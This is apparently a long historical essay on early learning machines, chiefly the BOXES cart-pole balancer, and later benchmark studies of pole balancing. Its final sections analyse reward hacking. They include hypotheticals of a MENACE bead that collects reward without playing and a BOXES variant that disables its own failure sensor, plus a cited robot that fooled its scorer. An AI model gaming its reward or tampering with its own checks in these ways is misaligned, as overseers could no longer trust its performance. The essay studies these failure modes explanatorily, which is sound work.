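P. E. K. Donaldson described an adaptive pole-balancer in 1960. Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith described another in "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems", which Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* dates to 1964. Both learned by imitating a controller that could already balance the pole. The controller supplied the correct push, and the machine adjusted itself until its output matched.

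Widrow and Smith used an Adaline, a device that multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and pushes left or right according to the sign of the sum. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College give figures for a later version by Tolat and Widrow. Its input was a pair of coarse pictures of the pole, 5 by 11 pixels each, taken a tenth of a second apart. A single picture would show the pole's angle but not which way it was moving. The Adaline had one weight for each of the 110 pixels in the pair, plus a threshold. A teacher gave the direction of the push for each of 4,225 pairs, and after 1,000 training cycles the error was down to 3.4%.

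At 20 decisions a second, a teacher who gave the correct answer for every decision would supply 72,000 answers in an hour. BOXES got one message per run, and the message didn't show which decisions were right or wrong.

Gaines and Quarmby (1968), in *The convergence of adaptive pattern classifiers in control systems*, explained why this kind of learning is harder to analyse than pattern recognition. The device has to learn about its environment while controlling it, and the feedback on its performance is "relative and global". In BOXES, a run of 150 decisions is better than a run of 100, but neither number shows which push was the mistake.

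### 225 boxes and one message

Four quantities describe the cart and pole at any moment: the cart's position, the pole's angle, and the speed at which each is changing. BOXES divided the position and the angle into five ranges each, and the two speeds into three each. That gives 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 combinations, each of which was a box.

MENACE had a similar number of boxes, but each stood for one exact position (or its reflections and rotations). A box in BOXES covers a range of situations. The same box might include a pole leaning by one degree and a pole leaning by four, so the program has to push the same way in both cases. But whatever it learns from one applies immediately to the other.

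With two possible pushes in each of 225 boxes, there are 2²²⁵ possible controllers, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷, which is too many to test one by one. BOXES instead kept separate records for each box, as MENACE had done.

The learning part of the program had no equations for the motion of the cart or the pole. *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart*, a set of notes from UNSW in Australia, calls this treating the process as a "black box". The program received the number of the current box and, at the end of the run, the failure signal.

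The failure signal is a single message, but its timing is informative. A failure that could come at any of 1,000 equally likely moments supplies about 10 bits, while the result of a game (win, draw or loss) supplies at most 1.6. BOXES used the timing by scoring each decision according to how long the run lasted after it.

### From one failure to the next decision

For each box the program stored four totals, two for left and two for right. The *life total* added up how long runs had lasted after the box used that direction, and the *usage total* counted how often it had done so. These 900 numbers are the parameters. The program changed them only between runs:

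1. At the start of a run, every box has a fixed decision, left or right, which it keeps until the run ends.
2. The program counts its decisions. Whenever the cart and pole enter a box, it records the count as an entry time.
3. When the failure signal arrives, the program subtracts each entry time from the final count. The result is the *life* of that entry, the number of decisions between it and the failure.
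4. It multiplies all the old totals by a decay factor, which UNSW puts at about 0.99. It then adds the new lives and the number of entries to the totals for the direction that the box used.
5. It updates the *merit*, an average of run lengths that gives more weight to recent runs, and from the merit it calculates a *target*.
6. It works out a value for each direction in each box, and the direction with the higher value becomes the box's decision for the next run.

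Suppose a run fails after 100 decisions, and one box, set to left, was entered at counts 20, 60 and 95. The three lives are 80, 40 and 5, a total of 125. If the box's totals for left were 500 over 8 uses before the run, they become 495 + 125 = 620 over 7.92 + 3 = 10.92 uses.

SNARC gave the largest reward to the most recent events, whereas BOXES gave the most recent decisions the lowest scores because they came just before a failure. A box that the cart and pole entered only at the start of runs would have long lives whichever way the program pushed the cart. Scores were therefore useless for comparing one box with another, and the program compared only left with right within the same box.

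The value of a direction is

value = (life total + K × target) / (usage total + K).

K is a constant, and the formula treats each direction as if it had already been used K times with a life equal to the target. For example, suppose K is 20 and the target is 100. If left has a life total of 600 over 10 uses, its value is (600 + 2,000)/30 = 86.7. Right is untried, so its value is 2,000/20 = 100, and the program chooses right for the next run.

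Left's actual average is 60. If right is no better, ten uses will bring its figure down to 86.7, the same as left's, and the two will then alternate. If right averages 80, its figure will take about 40 uses to fall that far, ignoring decay, so the better direction gets much more use but the other is still tried.

### How the target brings back a rejected push

GLEE abandoned a good reply after three early losses. BOXES had two defences against such premature fixation, the target and the decay.

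In this example the target stays at 100. Left has an average life of 90 over ten uses. Right is the better push, but it had three unlucky uses with a life of 10 each. The box then uses left once in every run, always with a life of 90.

| Further runs | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7 | 88.3 |
| 20 | 94.3 | 90.2 |
| 40 | 93.3 | 91.8 |
| 60 (if left continued) | 92.8 | 93.2 |

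Left's value falls towards its true average as the evidence builds up. Right's value rises towards the target because the decay gradually erases the three bad results. The two values cross after 56 runs, and the program tries right again.

This works only because the target is higher than what left is earning. With a target of 80, right could never rise above 80 and left would never fall below it, so the program would be stuck as GLEE was. Michie and Chambers calculated the target as a constant plus a multiple of the merit, so it rose as the program improved.

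Whether the merit alone would be a high enough target depends on how much the runs vary in length. If every run lasts 100 decisions and a box comes up evenly throughout, its average life is about 50, well below the merit. If the lengths vary a lot, most of the entries come from the long runs, and a box's average life can equal or exceed the merit. Setting the target somewhat above the merit leaves a margin for such cases.

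Like the "sliding origin" in Michie's earlier noughts-and-crosses program, the target depends on past performance, but it has a different effect. The sliding origin determined whether a result strengthened or weakened a move. The target affects how highly the program rates a direction when it has little evidence about it, without changing the record of what happened in a run.

### Four tests and an hour of balancing

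Michie and Chambers reported four tests in 1968, each a long series of runs on a simulated cart. The settings were identical, but BOXES finished the tests at very different levels of skill. In one run, it kept the pole up for more than 72,000 decisions, an hour of simulated time.

The program learned nothing during that hour, because the decisions in the boxes change only after a failure. It balanced the pole using a fixed list of 225 lefts and rights. The run shows that such a list can be good enough, which was not obvious given such coarse ranges and a motor that always pushes at full force.

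A single run of 72,000 decisions is weaker evidence of average performance. Suppose, as a rough model, that a fixed controller has the same small chance of failing at every decision. If its runs average 10,000 decisions, about one in 1,300 will pass 72,000, and a series of 1,000 runs has a slightly better than even chance of including such a run. If they average 36,000, about one in seven will pass 72,000. The merit is the safer measure of skill because it averages over many runs.

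A very long run also has a large effect on later runs. Suppose the merit is 500 after several hundred runs, and a run of 72,000 decisions then ends in failure. With a decay of 0.99, the merit jumps to about 1,215. A box entered 1,000 times at even intervals during the run now has an average life of about 36,000 for the direction it used. The other direction's value will be close to the target, which is far lower, so the box will keep its decision for a long time.

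That is mostly desirable, since the decision has just taken part in an hour of successful control. But the decision may also have caused the failure, and one entry with a life of 3 among a thousand lowers its average by only about 36, or a tenth of one percent. The average would drop noticeably only if the box had rarely come up earlier in the run.

### One wrong box can spoil its neighbours

The four tests shared their settings, but the runs started from different states, so the boxes gathered their early evidence in different orders. The order matters because the life of a decision depends on all the boxes that come after it, yet BOXES chooses for each box as if the others were fixed. Michie (1982) similarly described the groups of positions in noughts and crosses as "separate sub-domains".

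Suppose the pole in box A leans slightly to the right, so the correct push is to the right. That push leads to box B, which currently has the wrong decision, and the run soon fails. The wrong push, to the left, leads to box C, which has the correct decision, and the run lasts a little longer. With K = 20 and a target of 30, the values in box A are as follows.

| Push in box A | Next box | Uses | Average life | Value |
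|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (correct) | B, with the wrong decision | 10 | 5 | 21.7 |
| Left (wrong) | C, with the correct decision | 10 | 12 | 24.0 |

The program switches A to left. Its information is accurate, because runs do last longer when A chooses left and B stays as it is. But A's original decision was good, and it lost credit because of a mistake in B.

If B switches to the correct push, pushing right in A might lead to lives of 200. But A's totals date from before the switch, so A keeps pushing left. After about eight more uses, left's value falls below 21.7 and the program tries right again. If that leads to a life of 200, right's value rises to 27.4 and A keeps pushing right. If B is still wrong, pushing right leads to another life of 5 and A goes back to left.

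The order of events can prevent the correction. If most entries to B come through A, B gets hardly any new evidence while A pushes left. Pushing right from A won't look better until B improves, which can't happen until A pushes right. Entries from other boxes or the decay may break this deadlock. In another test with the same settings, B might settle first and the deadlock would never form. Such small accidents are enough to make identical programs develop different controllers.

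Michie and Chambers were interested in this sort of process for its own sake. Valsala Narayanan (2026), in *Biology in machine intelligence*, describes their chapter "BOXES as a model for pattern formation", written for a 1968 book by the biologist C. H. Waddington. The chapter compares the program with evolution, learning and morphogenesis, the process by which an embryo takes shape. Michie had been a geneticist before he turned to machines. A finished controller is a pattern of left and right regions spread over the 225 boxes. No part of the program plans the pattern as a whole, and each box settles on left or right according to what the others are doing.

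### What the failure signal rewards

BOXES rewards only putting off failure. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, wrote that a later learning controller balanced the pendulum "as a by-product of avoiding a cost signal", which is also true of BOXES.

Suppose one controller holds the pole within a degree of vertical for 9 seconds and then loses it. Another swings the pole almost to the limit on both sides while the cart lurches from end to end, and fails after 10 seconds. The first run lasted 180 decisions and the second 200, so the decisions in the second get longer lives. The totals don't depend on how upright the pole was or how smoothly the cart moved.

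The designers did close off one way of scoring well without balancing in one place. A pole can lean at a steady angle for as long as the cart accelerates steadily underneath it, like a person leaning forward on an accelerating bus. The acceleration needed is

a = g tan θ,

where θ is the angle from the vertical and g is 9.81 metres per second per second. For a lean of 5 degrees, a is 0.86. The motor has only one strength, but the program can get this acceleration on average by mixing its pushes. If each push accelerates the cart by 5 metres per second per second, about 59% of them have to be to the right.

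On an endless track the pole would never fall, but after one minute the cart would have covered a kilometre and a half and be travelling at about 185 kilometres an hour. If only a fallen pole counted as failure, this run would score as well as balancing on the spot.

Because reaching the end of the track counts as failure, the controller can't keep the pole up indefinitely by driving the cart in one direction. With 2 metres of track ahead, a cart that starts from rest and accelerates just enough to hold the pole at a 5-degree lean reaches the end in 2.2 seconds, after 43 decisions. A cart that rolls at a steady half metre per second under an upright pole takes 4 seconds, or 80 decisions. To last longer, the controller has to slow the cart and turn it round while keeping the pole up. A controller that keeps the cart on the track for an hour must have done this many times.

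The cart and pole can still swing violently without triggering the failure signal. This is hardly gaming the signal, because Michie stated the task as keeping the cart between the ends of the track and the pole's angle within a preset limit, and the signal marks failure to do exactly that. A designer who also wanted smooth motion would have had to include it in the signal.

The program could influence the failure test only by moving the cart and the pole. In the simulation, the computer compared the cart's calculated position and the pole's calculated angle with fixed limits. Pushing the cart left or right could change the position and angle, but not the limits or the comparison.

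### The simulated cart and the real one

Accounts of BOXES can mix up work from different years. A FORTRAN program dates from 1961, before Chambers was involved. The four tests and the hour-long run come from the simulation published in 1968, in which the cart and pole existed only as equations.

BOXES was also tested on a physical cart, which Michie described in 1982 as motor-controlled and running on a straight, bounded track. The program had to make 20 left-right decisions a second. Michie called the tests successful but gave no balancing times, and the hour of balancing should not be credited to this cart. The chapter in Waddington's book also presents the problem as one of controlling a physical apparatus. Valsala Narayanan reports that the apparatus's properties were more or less unknown at first, and that trials and failures were the only source of information.

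A real cart is harder to work with than a simulated one. Its wheels have friction, its motor takes time to reverse, and its sensors may be slightly wrong. After every failure, someone or something has to stand the pole up again. A simulation can also run through its failures as fast as the computer allows, while a real cart has to run every trial in real time.

A later rig at Liverpool Polytechnic gives some idea of how a person compared with the machine. David Russell, an engineer who came across the BOXES work in 1973, built up a team there to try the method on real equipment. In the acknowledgements to *The BOXES Methodology* (2022), Russell recalls that his colleague Steve Rees spent countless hours over four years trying to beat the machine by hand. Rees was delighted when he achieved a controlled run of 10 seconds, which the machine reached after an hour or so of training.

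At 20 decisions a second, 10 seconds is 200 decisions, compared with 72,000 in the simulated run. The comparison is loose because the Liverpool rig was a different machine and 10 seconds was not necessarily its best time. Still, 10 seconds could be very hard for a person to match, even though it looks trivial beside the simulated hour.

Jervis and Fallside wrote in 1992 that, as far as they were aware, theirs was the first reinforcement learning controller to learn on a real inverted pendulum in real time. Russell had already given a talk about the Liverpool work at the Turing Institute in Glasgow in March 1990, and Michie had described the Edinburgh cart even earlier. Jervis and Fallside may not have known of these machines, or may not have counted BOXES as the same kind of controller.

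### Learning from a human tutor

According to Michie, the physical system's program could learn by trial and error, from a human tutor's demonstrations, or from both, so it did not have to learn from failure alone. In *Man-Machine Co-operation on a Learning Task*, Chambers and Michie (1969) gave the wider reason for their interest in human tutoring. They expected people and machines to build strategies together, each contributing something the other could not easily provide.

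BOXES could learn from a tutor's decisions with very little change, because its totals record which way the cart was pushed and how long the run lasted afterwards, but not who chose the push. Suppose a tutor keeps the pole up for 200 decisions and pushes left on ten evenly spaced entries to one box, so that the average life is about 100 decisions. With K = 20 and a target of 30, left's value becomes (1,000 + 600)/30 = 53, while an untried right stays at 30, so the program will push left in that box on its next run.

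This differs from how Donaldson or Widrow and Smith used a teacher. An Adaline treats the teacher's push as correct and adjusts towards it. BOXES would still rate the tutor's push by the time to failure, and could later replace it with one that delayed failure longer.

The tutor's mistakes would enter the totals in the same way. If the tutor pushes the wrong way once and recovers with several good pushes, the run may go on for another 150 decisions, and the wrong push gets a life of 150. A tutor may also push left on one visit to a box and right on the next. Both directions then collect long lives from the same run, and the difference between them may depend mainly on which was tried first.

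## What later tests of pole balancing revealed

In the hour-long run of 1968, BOXES found a list of pushes that kept one simulated pole up, but the run didn't establish whether the program had learned to balance poles in general. Most of the evidence on that question comes from researchers who returned to the task in the 1980s and 1990s, partly to build better learners and partly to find out how well a program could do without learning.

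### A learner that predicts its own failure

In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (1983), Barto, Sutton and Anderson compared BOXES with a two-part learner they had built. One part chooses the push. The other, the *critic*, predicts failure and sends the first part a signal at every step, so the learner can improve while the pole is still up. Minsky had wanted U to do much the same.

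Soller and Cotter copied this set-up in *Generality Vs. Speed Of Convergence In the Cart-Pole Balancer*. The track ran 2.4 metres either side of the centre, a run ended if the pole leaned more than 12 degrees, and the program chose a push 50 times a second. The program used six ranges for the pole's angle and three for each of the other quantities, which made 162 boxes, compared with 225 in BOXES. Every run began with the cart at rest in the middle and the pole upright.

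The part that chooses each push stores a weight for each box. The weight's sign determines the direction of the push, apart from a little random noise. Each box also has an eligibility trace, which serves the same purpose as SNARC's capacitors and loses 10% of its value at every step. The failure signal is −1 when a run ends and 0 otherwise. Without the critic, the weights change only at a failure, when the program shifts each recently used weight away from the push it produced. A push made a full second before the fall has about half a percent of its trace left, so nearly all the blame goes to pushes made in the last half second, when it may already be too late to save the pole.

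The critic stores a forecast f for each box. It starts at 0 and becomes more negative the sooner failure tends to follow. After each step the critic sends

signal = r + γf′ − f,

where r is the failure signal, f is the forecast for the previous box and f′ the forecast for the present one (0 if the run has ended). γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. The critic uses the same signal to correct its own forecasts.

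Suppose γ is 0.95, and the critic's forecasts are −0.2 for box A and −0.7 for the more dangerous box B. Moving from A to B produces a signal of −0.47, which acts as a penalty, and moving back produces +0.51. If the pole falls from B, the signal is only −0.3, because the forecast for B already included most of the penalty for falling.

A learner that shuttled between A and B would at first gain about 0.05 on each round trip, apparently for nothing. As the trips continued without a fall, the critic's corrections would bring both forecasts towards 0, and the gain would shrink. Here γ has the same effect as g below 1 in the example of U's feedback loop. The critic also can't settle on a forecast of 0 everywhere, the kind of empty solution that worried Samuel, because each fall brings a −1 that the critic does not control.

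The two-part learner kept the pole up for more than 60,000 steps before its 100th failure, while BOXES had needed about 600 runs to reach 72,000 decisions. These results are hard to compare because the two programs used different boxes and different time steps. The later program's steps lasted 0.02 seconds and those of BOXES lasted 0.05, so 60,000 steps is 20 minutes of balancing, while 72,000 decisions is an hour.

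Soller and Cotter's results show more clearly what the critic contributed. They report that the learner found a lasting solution within 3,000 failures when it had the critic. They then removed the critic and required the learner to balance the pole for 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours), twice the limit Barto and colleagues had used. Over ten attempts from random weights, training took an average of 106,987 failures, and one attempt still had not reached the target at the cut-off of 200,000.

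BOXES also had no critic, and it learned in hundreds of runs, though to a lower standard. It probably learned because it scored a decision made 500 steps before the fall much higher than one made 50 steps before, whereas a trace that fades within a second gives almost no weight to either.

Soller and Cotter also tried mixing in random sets of weights, with a probability of about 1/k at the kth attempt. Like Robbins's scheduled coin tosses, these random trials become rarer but never stop, which guarantees eventual success. The average fell to 91,145 failures, but three of the ten runs missed the target instead of one. In 200,000 failures the rule would produce only about 12 random sets, so the guarantee can hardly have mattered, and the lower average may well be luck.

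### Expert in half of the boxes

Soller and Cotter found that a successful run used, on average, only 80 of the 162 boxes. The cart and pole had entered a *limit cycle*, a repeating pattern of small swings that took them through the same boxes. The decisions in the other 82 boxes made no difference, so changing them in every possible way gives 2⁸², or about 5 × 10²⁴, controllers that would all have produced the same run.

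Some of those unused decisions would be left over from early failures, and others from the random starting weights. A new starting position could lead the system to use any of them.

BOXES had the same weakness. Sammut and Michie (1991) reported in *Controlling a Black-Box Simulation of a Spacecraft* that after one successful attempt, the controller usually worked well in only a limited range of situations. If they started the cart and pole somewhere else, it could fail quickly.

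They got round this by training the program many times and pooling the results. The pooled controller could be written as a short list of rules. It checks how fast the pole is turning, then the pole's angle, then the cart's speed, then the cart's position, and acts on the first that has crossed a threshold. In 1987, Makarovic had derived a rule with the same logical structure from the equations of motion. So trial and error could uncover a general method of balancing, but a single successful series of runs usually produced only part of it.

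### Fast learners and fragile controllers

Researchers often compared learners by counting the failures before the first long run. In *Is Learning Rate a Good Performance Criterion for Learning?*, Sammut and Cribb (1990) asked whether this was the right measure. The largest test of that question came from the same university, UNSW.

In UNSW's version of BOXES, each run starts from a random position, and training ends after the first run of 10,000 steps. Pendrith, in *On Reinforcement Learning of Control Actions in Noisy and Non-Markovian Domains*, compared this program with four others, including the two-part learner of 1983 and *Q-learning*. Q-learning estimates the future reward for each push in each box, and corrects the estimate after every step using the best estimate for the next box.

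Pendrith added random disturbances to the simulated cart and pole, at nine levels and in two ways, and trained each program 20 times under each condition, for a total of 1,800 training series. After a program's first long run, Pendrith froze its decisions and gave it 20 more runs from random starting positions. Its robustness score was the number of these runs it survived.

BOXES learned quickly and consistently, but its finished controllers were in general the least robust, especially when the disturbances were small. Q-learning was among the most robust but extremely slow. At the highest level of disturbance, it needed roughly a thousand times as many runs as BOXES. The two-part learner came between them in robustness. It typically learned about as fast as BOXES, which suggests a smaller advantage than the 1983 figures did, but a few of its training series took days of computer time.

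Pendrith had expected a trade-off between speed and quality, which would explain the difference, but the evidence was mixed. One of the study's new programs, P-Trace, waits until the end of a run before assigning credit, as BOXES does, yet its controllers were far more robust. The other, Q-Trace, combined that method with Q-learning and was much faster than plain Q-learning and at least as robust. Pendrith suspected that BOXES suffered from the way it explores, but called this speculation. The suspicion is reasonable because BOXES keeps every decision fixed until the run ends, while the new programs sometimes try a push at random.

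All 1,800 training series ended in success, yet the robustness scores of all five programs fell towards zero at the highest levels of disturbance. A program could succeed in training and still score poorly because training stopped at the first success, which could be due to luck.

Suppose a learner's chance of surviving a full-length run starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each run. About half of such learners will have had their first success by the 12th run. Their chance of repeating it is then at most 12%, so they would survive about two of the 20 test runs. With 50 more runs of training, they would survive about 12. The problem is worse with strong disturbances, which can keep the chance of success low however long the learner trains, even though a program that keeps trying will eventually succeed once.

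This means that the number of failures before the first success is a poor measure of what a program has learned. It doesn't explain why BOXES scored lower than the others, since all five programs stopped in the same way.

### What random search can do

In *A cartpole experiment benchmark for trainable controllers* (1993), Geva and Sitte compared learning with random search. They used linear controllers, which choose the push from a weighted sum, as Widrow and Smith's Adaline did. They picked the weights at random instead of training them, and quickly found controllers that balanced the pole from a wide range of starting conditions.

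Geva and Sitte concluded that finding a satisfactory controller is not enough to show that a training method is effective. They found the published results for methods of training without a teacher hard to compare, and for most of these methods they saw no clear evidence of an advantage over random search. They then reformulated the task as a stricter test. In *Performance of temporal differences and reinforcement learning in the cart-pole experiment* (1993), they also proposed separate criteria for training and for the resulting control, and applied them to the two-part learner.

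Soller and Cotter measured how easy pole balancing can be. Their simplest controller had only two weights, one for the pole's angle and one for how fast the pole was turning. They drew both at random between −50 and 50, and 12% of the pairs worked, so random guessing would take about eight attempts on average. In all the working pairs, both weights were negative, so someone who knew to try only negative weights would succeed almost half the time.

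Soller and Cotter also tried 100,000 random sets of weights for the 162 boxes, and the best kept the pole up for 27 seconds. Good weights are harder to find at random for boxes than for a linear controller, which applies the same few weights in every situation, because the decision in each box has to be right separately.

BOXES therefore did better against chance than Friedberg's program-writing learner. Nobody seems to have tested random tables on the original 225 boxes, but a few hundred runs of blind guessing are very unlikely to have found a table that kept the pole up for an hour, so the program did learn. Its success is less impressive as evidence of skill, because two suitable numbers can do the same job from the usual starting position.

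The two-weight controller receives no information about the cart, yet it can pass the test while missing that half of the task. Soller and Cotter explained that it didn't need this information because most of the successful controllers settled into small swings around the centre of the track.

Suppose the cart is already rolling to the right at half a metre per second when the run starts. If friction is negligible, this doesn't affect the pole, just as a pole is no harder to balance on a smoothly moving train. The controller makes the same pushes as before and the pole stays up. But the cart keeps its extra half metre per second and reaches the end of the track after about five seconds, or 240 steps. Even at five centimetres per second, it would get there in under a minute.

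Soller and Cotter thought that a different starting position would matter only near the ends of the track. They were right for this controller, since starting a metre off centre just shifts the whole pattern of swings by a metre, but starting at a different speed makes the controller fail.

The same problem turned up 25 years later in harder tests, in which simulated robots learn to walk and run. In *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht used a search that makes small random changes to the weights of a linear controller and follows the ones that help. This is more than blind guessing but much simpler than the leading methods, and under the usual scoring it needed no more practice than they did. More rigorous tests by Mania and colleagues showed that the usual scoring had been too optimistic.

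### Gaming the signal or training too narrowly

A controller that fails whenever the cart is rolling has earned a perfect record without being able to do what its designer presumably wanted, and in that sense it has gamed the signal. More practice from the same start will not help, because the program never receives a failure signal to learn from. More practice would not help the rat on the misplaced pressure plate either.

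But the rat gets its food without running to the end of the arm, whereas the controller does keep the pole up and the cart on the track for as long as its record shows. Its signal is accurate, and would be just as accurate if the cart started out rolling, when the run would end in failure within seconds. The fault is in the choice of starting positions, none of which exposed this weakness. On this view the controller was trained too narrowly, like Brooks's MENACE after thousands of games against a perfect player.

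Varying the starting states while keeping the reward signal fixed can show whether a fault comes from narrow training or from the signal. If the controller then fails, its training was too narrow. If it still scores well while doing the wrong thing, the signal is at fault. For example, a controller that held the pole up by accelerating along an endless track would pass from almost any start, so only a change to the signal could reveal the problem.

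By this test, the fragile pole-balancers were fragile mainly because their training was narrow. Sammut and Michie could fix them by pooling experience from many training series, without changing what counted as failure. Random starts alone did not fully solve the problem, as Pendrith's results for BOXES show, because a program that stops training at its first success may have tried very few of them.

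Sammut and Michie's spacecraft experiment came closer to showing a fault in the failure signal. Their client supplied a simulated satellite and wanted it steadied with as little propellant as possible. The simulation signalled failure if the satellite turned too far or too fast, but not if it wasted propellant. Their first controller, adapted from the rules for the cart and pole, always fired its thrusters at full force. It steadied the satellite in 8,700 seconds and used 11.2 units of propellant. Controlling the three axes separately cut this to 4,090 seconds and 7.68 units. Gentler thrusts then cut the propellant to 1.66 units but raised the time to 5,290 seconds.

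Sammut and Michie made each of these changes by hand, after looking at how much propellant the previous version had used. No learning took place on the satellite. A version of BOXES that received only the failure signal would not have ranked the third controller above the first, from any starting position.

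## What the machines could exploit, and why gaming stayed hidden

In SNARC, MENACE and BOXES, as in Sammut and Michie's satellite, the signal did not cover everything the designer wanted, yet nobody who built or ran them reported signal gaming. The table shows the answers to the four questions about reward wiring for each machine. Its last row lists unwanted behaviour that could have earned a good signal.

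| | SNARC | MENACE | BOXES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what judges? | A person watching the lights, or an outside circuit | The person at the table, who reads the board | A comparison of position and angle with fixed limits |
| What does the judge send back? | One reward, the same for all 40 units | Three beads, one bead, or the loss of a bead | One failure message, whose timing gives a count |
| What does the signal change? | The knobs of units that fired recently | The beads in the boxes used during the game | Life and usage totals for left and right |
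| What can the machine's actions reach? | What the operator sees | The result of the game | The motion of the cart and pole |
| What could it exploit? | An operator's liking for near misses | An opponent who fails to punish blunders | A signal that ignores violent swinging |

In the last row, only the MENACE entry comes from observation. Child and Brooks saw the machine learn poor moves from weak opponents. The SNARC entry is an inference from the circuit, and the BOXES entry follows from its scoring rule.

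Several features of the machines might explain why so little gaming was visible. Their actions could not affect the judge or the reward signal, the score closely tracked the goal, the designer had listed every situation and action, and a person watched or ran each trial. Not all of these features hold for all three machines, so comparing the machines can test the explanations against one another.

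### No route to the judge

The published descriptions show that no bead in MENACE and no push in BOXES could alter the reward. The evidence for SNARC is weaker, because nobody can now inspect its plugboard for a misplaced cable.

The machines had no way to reach their own reward mechanisms, which explains why nobody saw tampering, but this does not rule out other kinds of gaming. The imaginary rat that stopped on the pressure plate never touched the feeder or its cable. Child's MENACE learned bad moves from a random opponent without access to its own beads.

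### A score close to the goal

Minsky noted in 1961 that most experiments of the time used well-defined problems, such as theorem-proving or games "with precise rules for play and scoring". Such problems give the programmer a systematic way to decide whether a solution is acceptable. In noughts and crosses, three in a row is the whole object of the game. The limits on the track and the angle likewise covered most of what Michie wanted BOXES to do. SNARC fits this explanation least well, because its operator rewarded whatever looked good.

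In three cases where the score was further from the goal, trouble appeared or the designer foresaw it. Samuel needed a fixed term to keep his checkers program from making its error vanish in a useless way. Child scored his machine against a random player, and it made irrational moves. The satellite's failure signal left out a cost that mattered to the client. The sample is small and unsystematic, but it suggests that the closeness of the score to the goal explains much of why gaming stayed hidden.

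### A complete list of moves

Michie wrote that his method was adequate if the choice-points were few enough "to be individually listed". MENACE had a box for each position, and BOXES had 225 boxes with two decisions each. SNARC had no such list, and its forty randomly wired units, each either active or inactive, allowed about a trillion patterns.

A list of a machine's possible actions lets its designer check for dangerous ones. Anyone could read MENACE's nine colours in a minute and confirm that none of them meant "take some beads". But the list doesn't show how much reward each action will bring, so a designer could read every entry and still miss a blunder that brings high reward against a weak opponent.

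MENACE's list was also incomplete, because Michie's 1963 paper gave no rule for an empty box. If the operator treated resignations as void games, the machine could avoid every further penalty by reaching this unlisted state.

### Someone at the table

In the first tournament, Michie moved every bead himself, so he would have noticed at once if the machine had started gaining beads without playing. But the Pegasus program played a game a second, and the simulated BOXES made 72,000 decisions in its longest run. Nobody can have followed those one by one, and nobody reported gaming in them either, so human supervision can't generally explain the lack of reports. Gaming may also have occurred in the faster programs without anyone looking closely enough to see it.

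When the person watching a learning machine also judges it, the machine has something to exploit. Gaming the reward signal is now usually called *reward hacking*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) includes the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but placed itself between the camera and the object in a way that fooled the model scoring it. An operator who watched SNARC's lights saw even less of what was going on.

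The machines did not tamper with their rewards because they had no way to act on the judge, and the documents support this explanation well. The score was also close to the goal, which probably explains most of why other kinds of gaming did not appear, but that is an inference.

### A bead for collecting beads

The learning rules themselves gave no protection against gaming, as a small change to MENACE's opening box shows. Suppose the operator adds four blue beads to the usual 12, and blue means "collect three beads without playing". When a blue bead rolls to the front, the operator adds three more blue beads and the game ends. Suppose also that every other opening leads to a draw, the best possible result against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and earns one bead.

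Blue's share starts at 4/16, or 1/4. If the box holds b blue beads and m others, the average gain from one visit is

- 3b/(b + m) blue beads;
- m/(b + m) other beads.

The number of blue beads grows at three times the proportional rate of the others, so by the time the other beads have multiplied by k, the blue ones have multiplied by about k³.

| Other beads | Blue beads | Blue's share | Visits to the box |
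|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 25% | 0 |
| 24 | 32 | 57% | 21 |
| 36 | 108 | 75% | 59 |
| 60 | 500 | 89% | 213 |
| 120 | 4,000 | 97% | 1,440 |

These figures use the average result of each random draw. A box in which blue seldom came up early could take two or three times as long. But no outcome in this example removes a bead, and blue always brings a larger reward than the alternatives, so its share approaches 1 with probability 1. Over 220 visits, the length of Michie's first tournament, the machine would play noughts and crosses only about 50 times.

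Michie's moving baseline would not have helped. Suppose collecting counts as a win, worth 1, and a draw is worth 0. With a multiplier of 2 and an average past result of 0.5, each collection multiplies blue's odds by 1.41. Each drawn game multiplies the odds of its opening by 0.71, so the program now becomes less likely to play, even if its play is perfect.

The altered machine uses the same boxes, shaking and rule for adding beads. The only change is that one of its actions leads straight to the reward. Stopping the rewards would not fix the problem quickly. If the operator stopped rewarding blue when the box held 500 blue beads and 60 others, but left those beads in place, the next draw would still have about a nine in ten chance of being blue.

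### BOXES with a switch for its failure sensor

A modified version of BOXES could have a third decision in every box, switching off the sensor that reports a fallen pole or a cart at the end of the track. Somebody would switch the sensor back on before each new run.

Sooner or later the cart and pole enter a box whose current decision is the switch. The pole falls about a second later, but no failure signal arrives and the program keeps counting. BOXES changes its totals only after a failure, so it learns nothing more from this point. The count passes that of every earlier run while the pole lies on the track, and the run continues until someone intervenes. This takes only one use of the switch, which the program has not learned to favour.

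Suppose somebody notices after 10,000 counts and ends the run by hand, and the program treats this as an ordinary failure. The switch gets a life of about 10,000. With K = 20 and a target of 100, its value in that box becomes (10,000 + 2,000)/21, or 571. A push that has averaged 60 over ten uses has a value of 87, so the program will choose the switch the next time it starts a run. Every push that came before the switch also gets a life of more than 10,000, so the program will favour whatever led it to the switch.

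The target would help spread the habit. An untried decision has a value equal to the target, so any box whose pushes have lower values would try the switch.

### Rats that controlled their own reward

James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University gave rats this kind of control. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) describes how they implanted electrodes in the rats' brains and let the animals deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever.

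The discovery was an accident. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, quotes Olds's account of an electrode that missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway. The rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current. The experimenters could lead it almost anywhere by giving it a small shock for every step in the right direction.

In the lever experiments, the current was on for three hours each day and off for half an hour. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. For the four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* gives a response rate of 75–92% with the current on and 6–21% with it off. The effect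 depended on the electrode's location, as three rats with electrodes elsewhere never pressed while the current was on.

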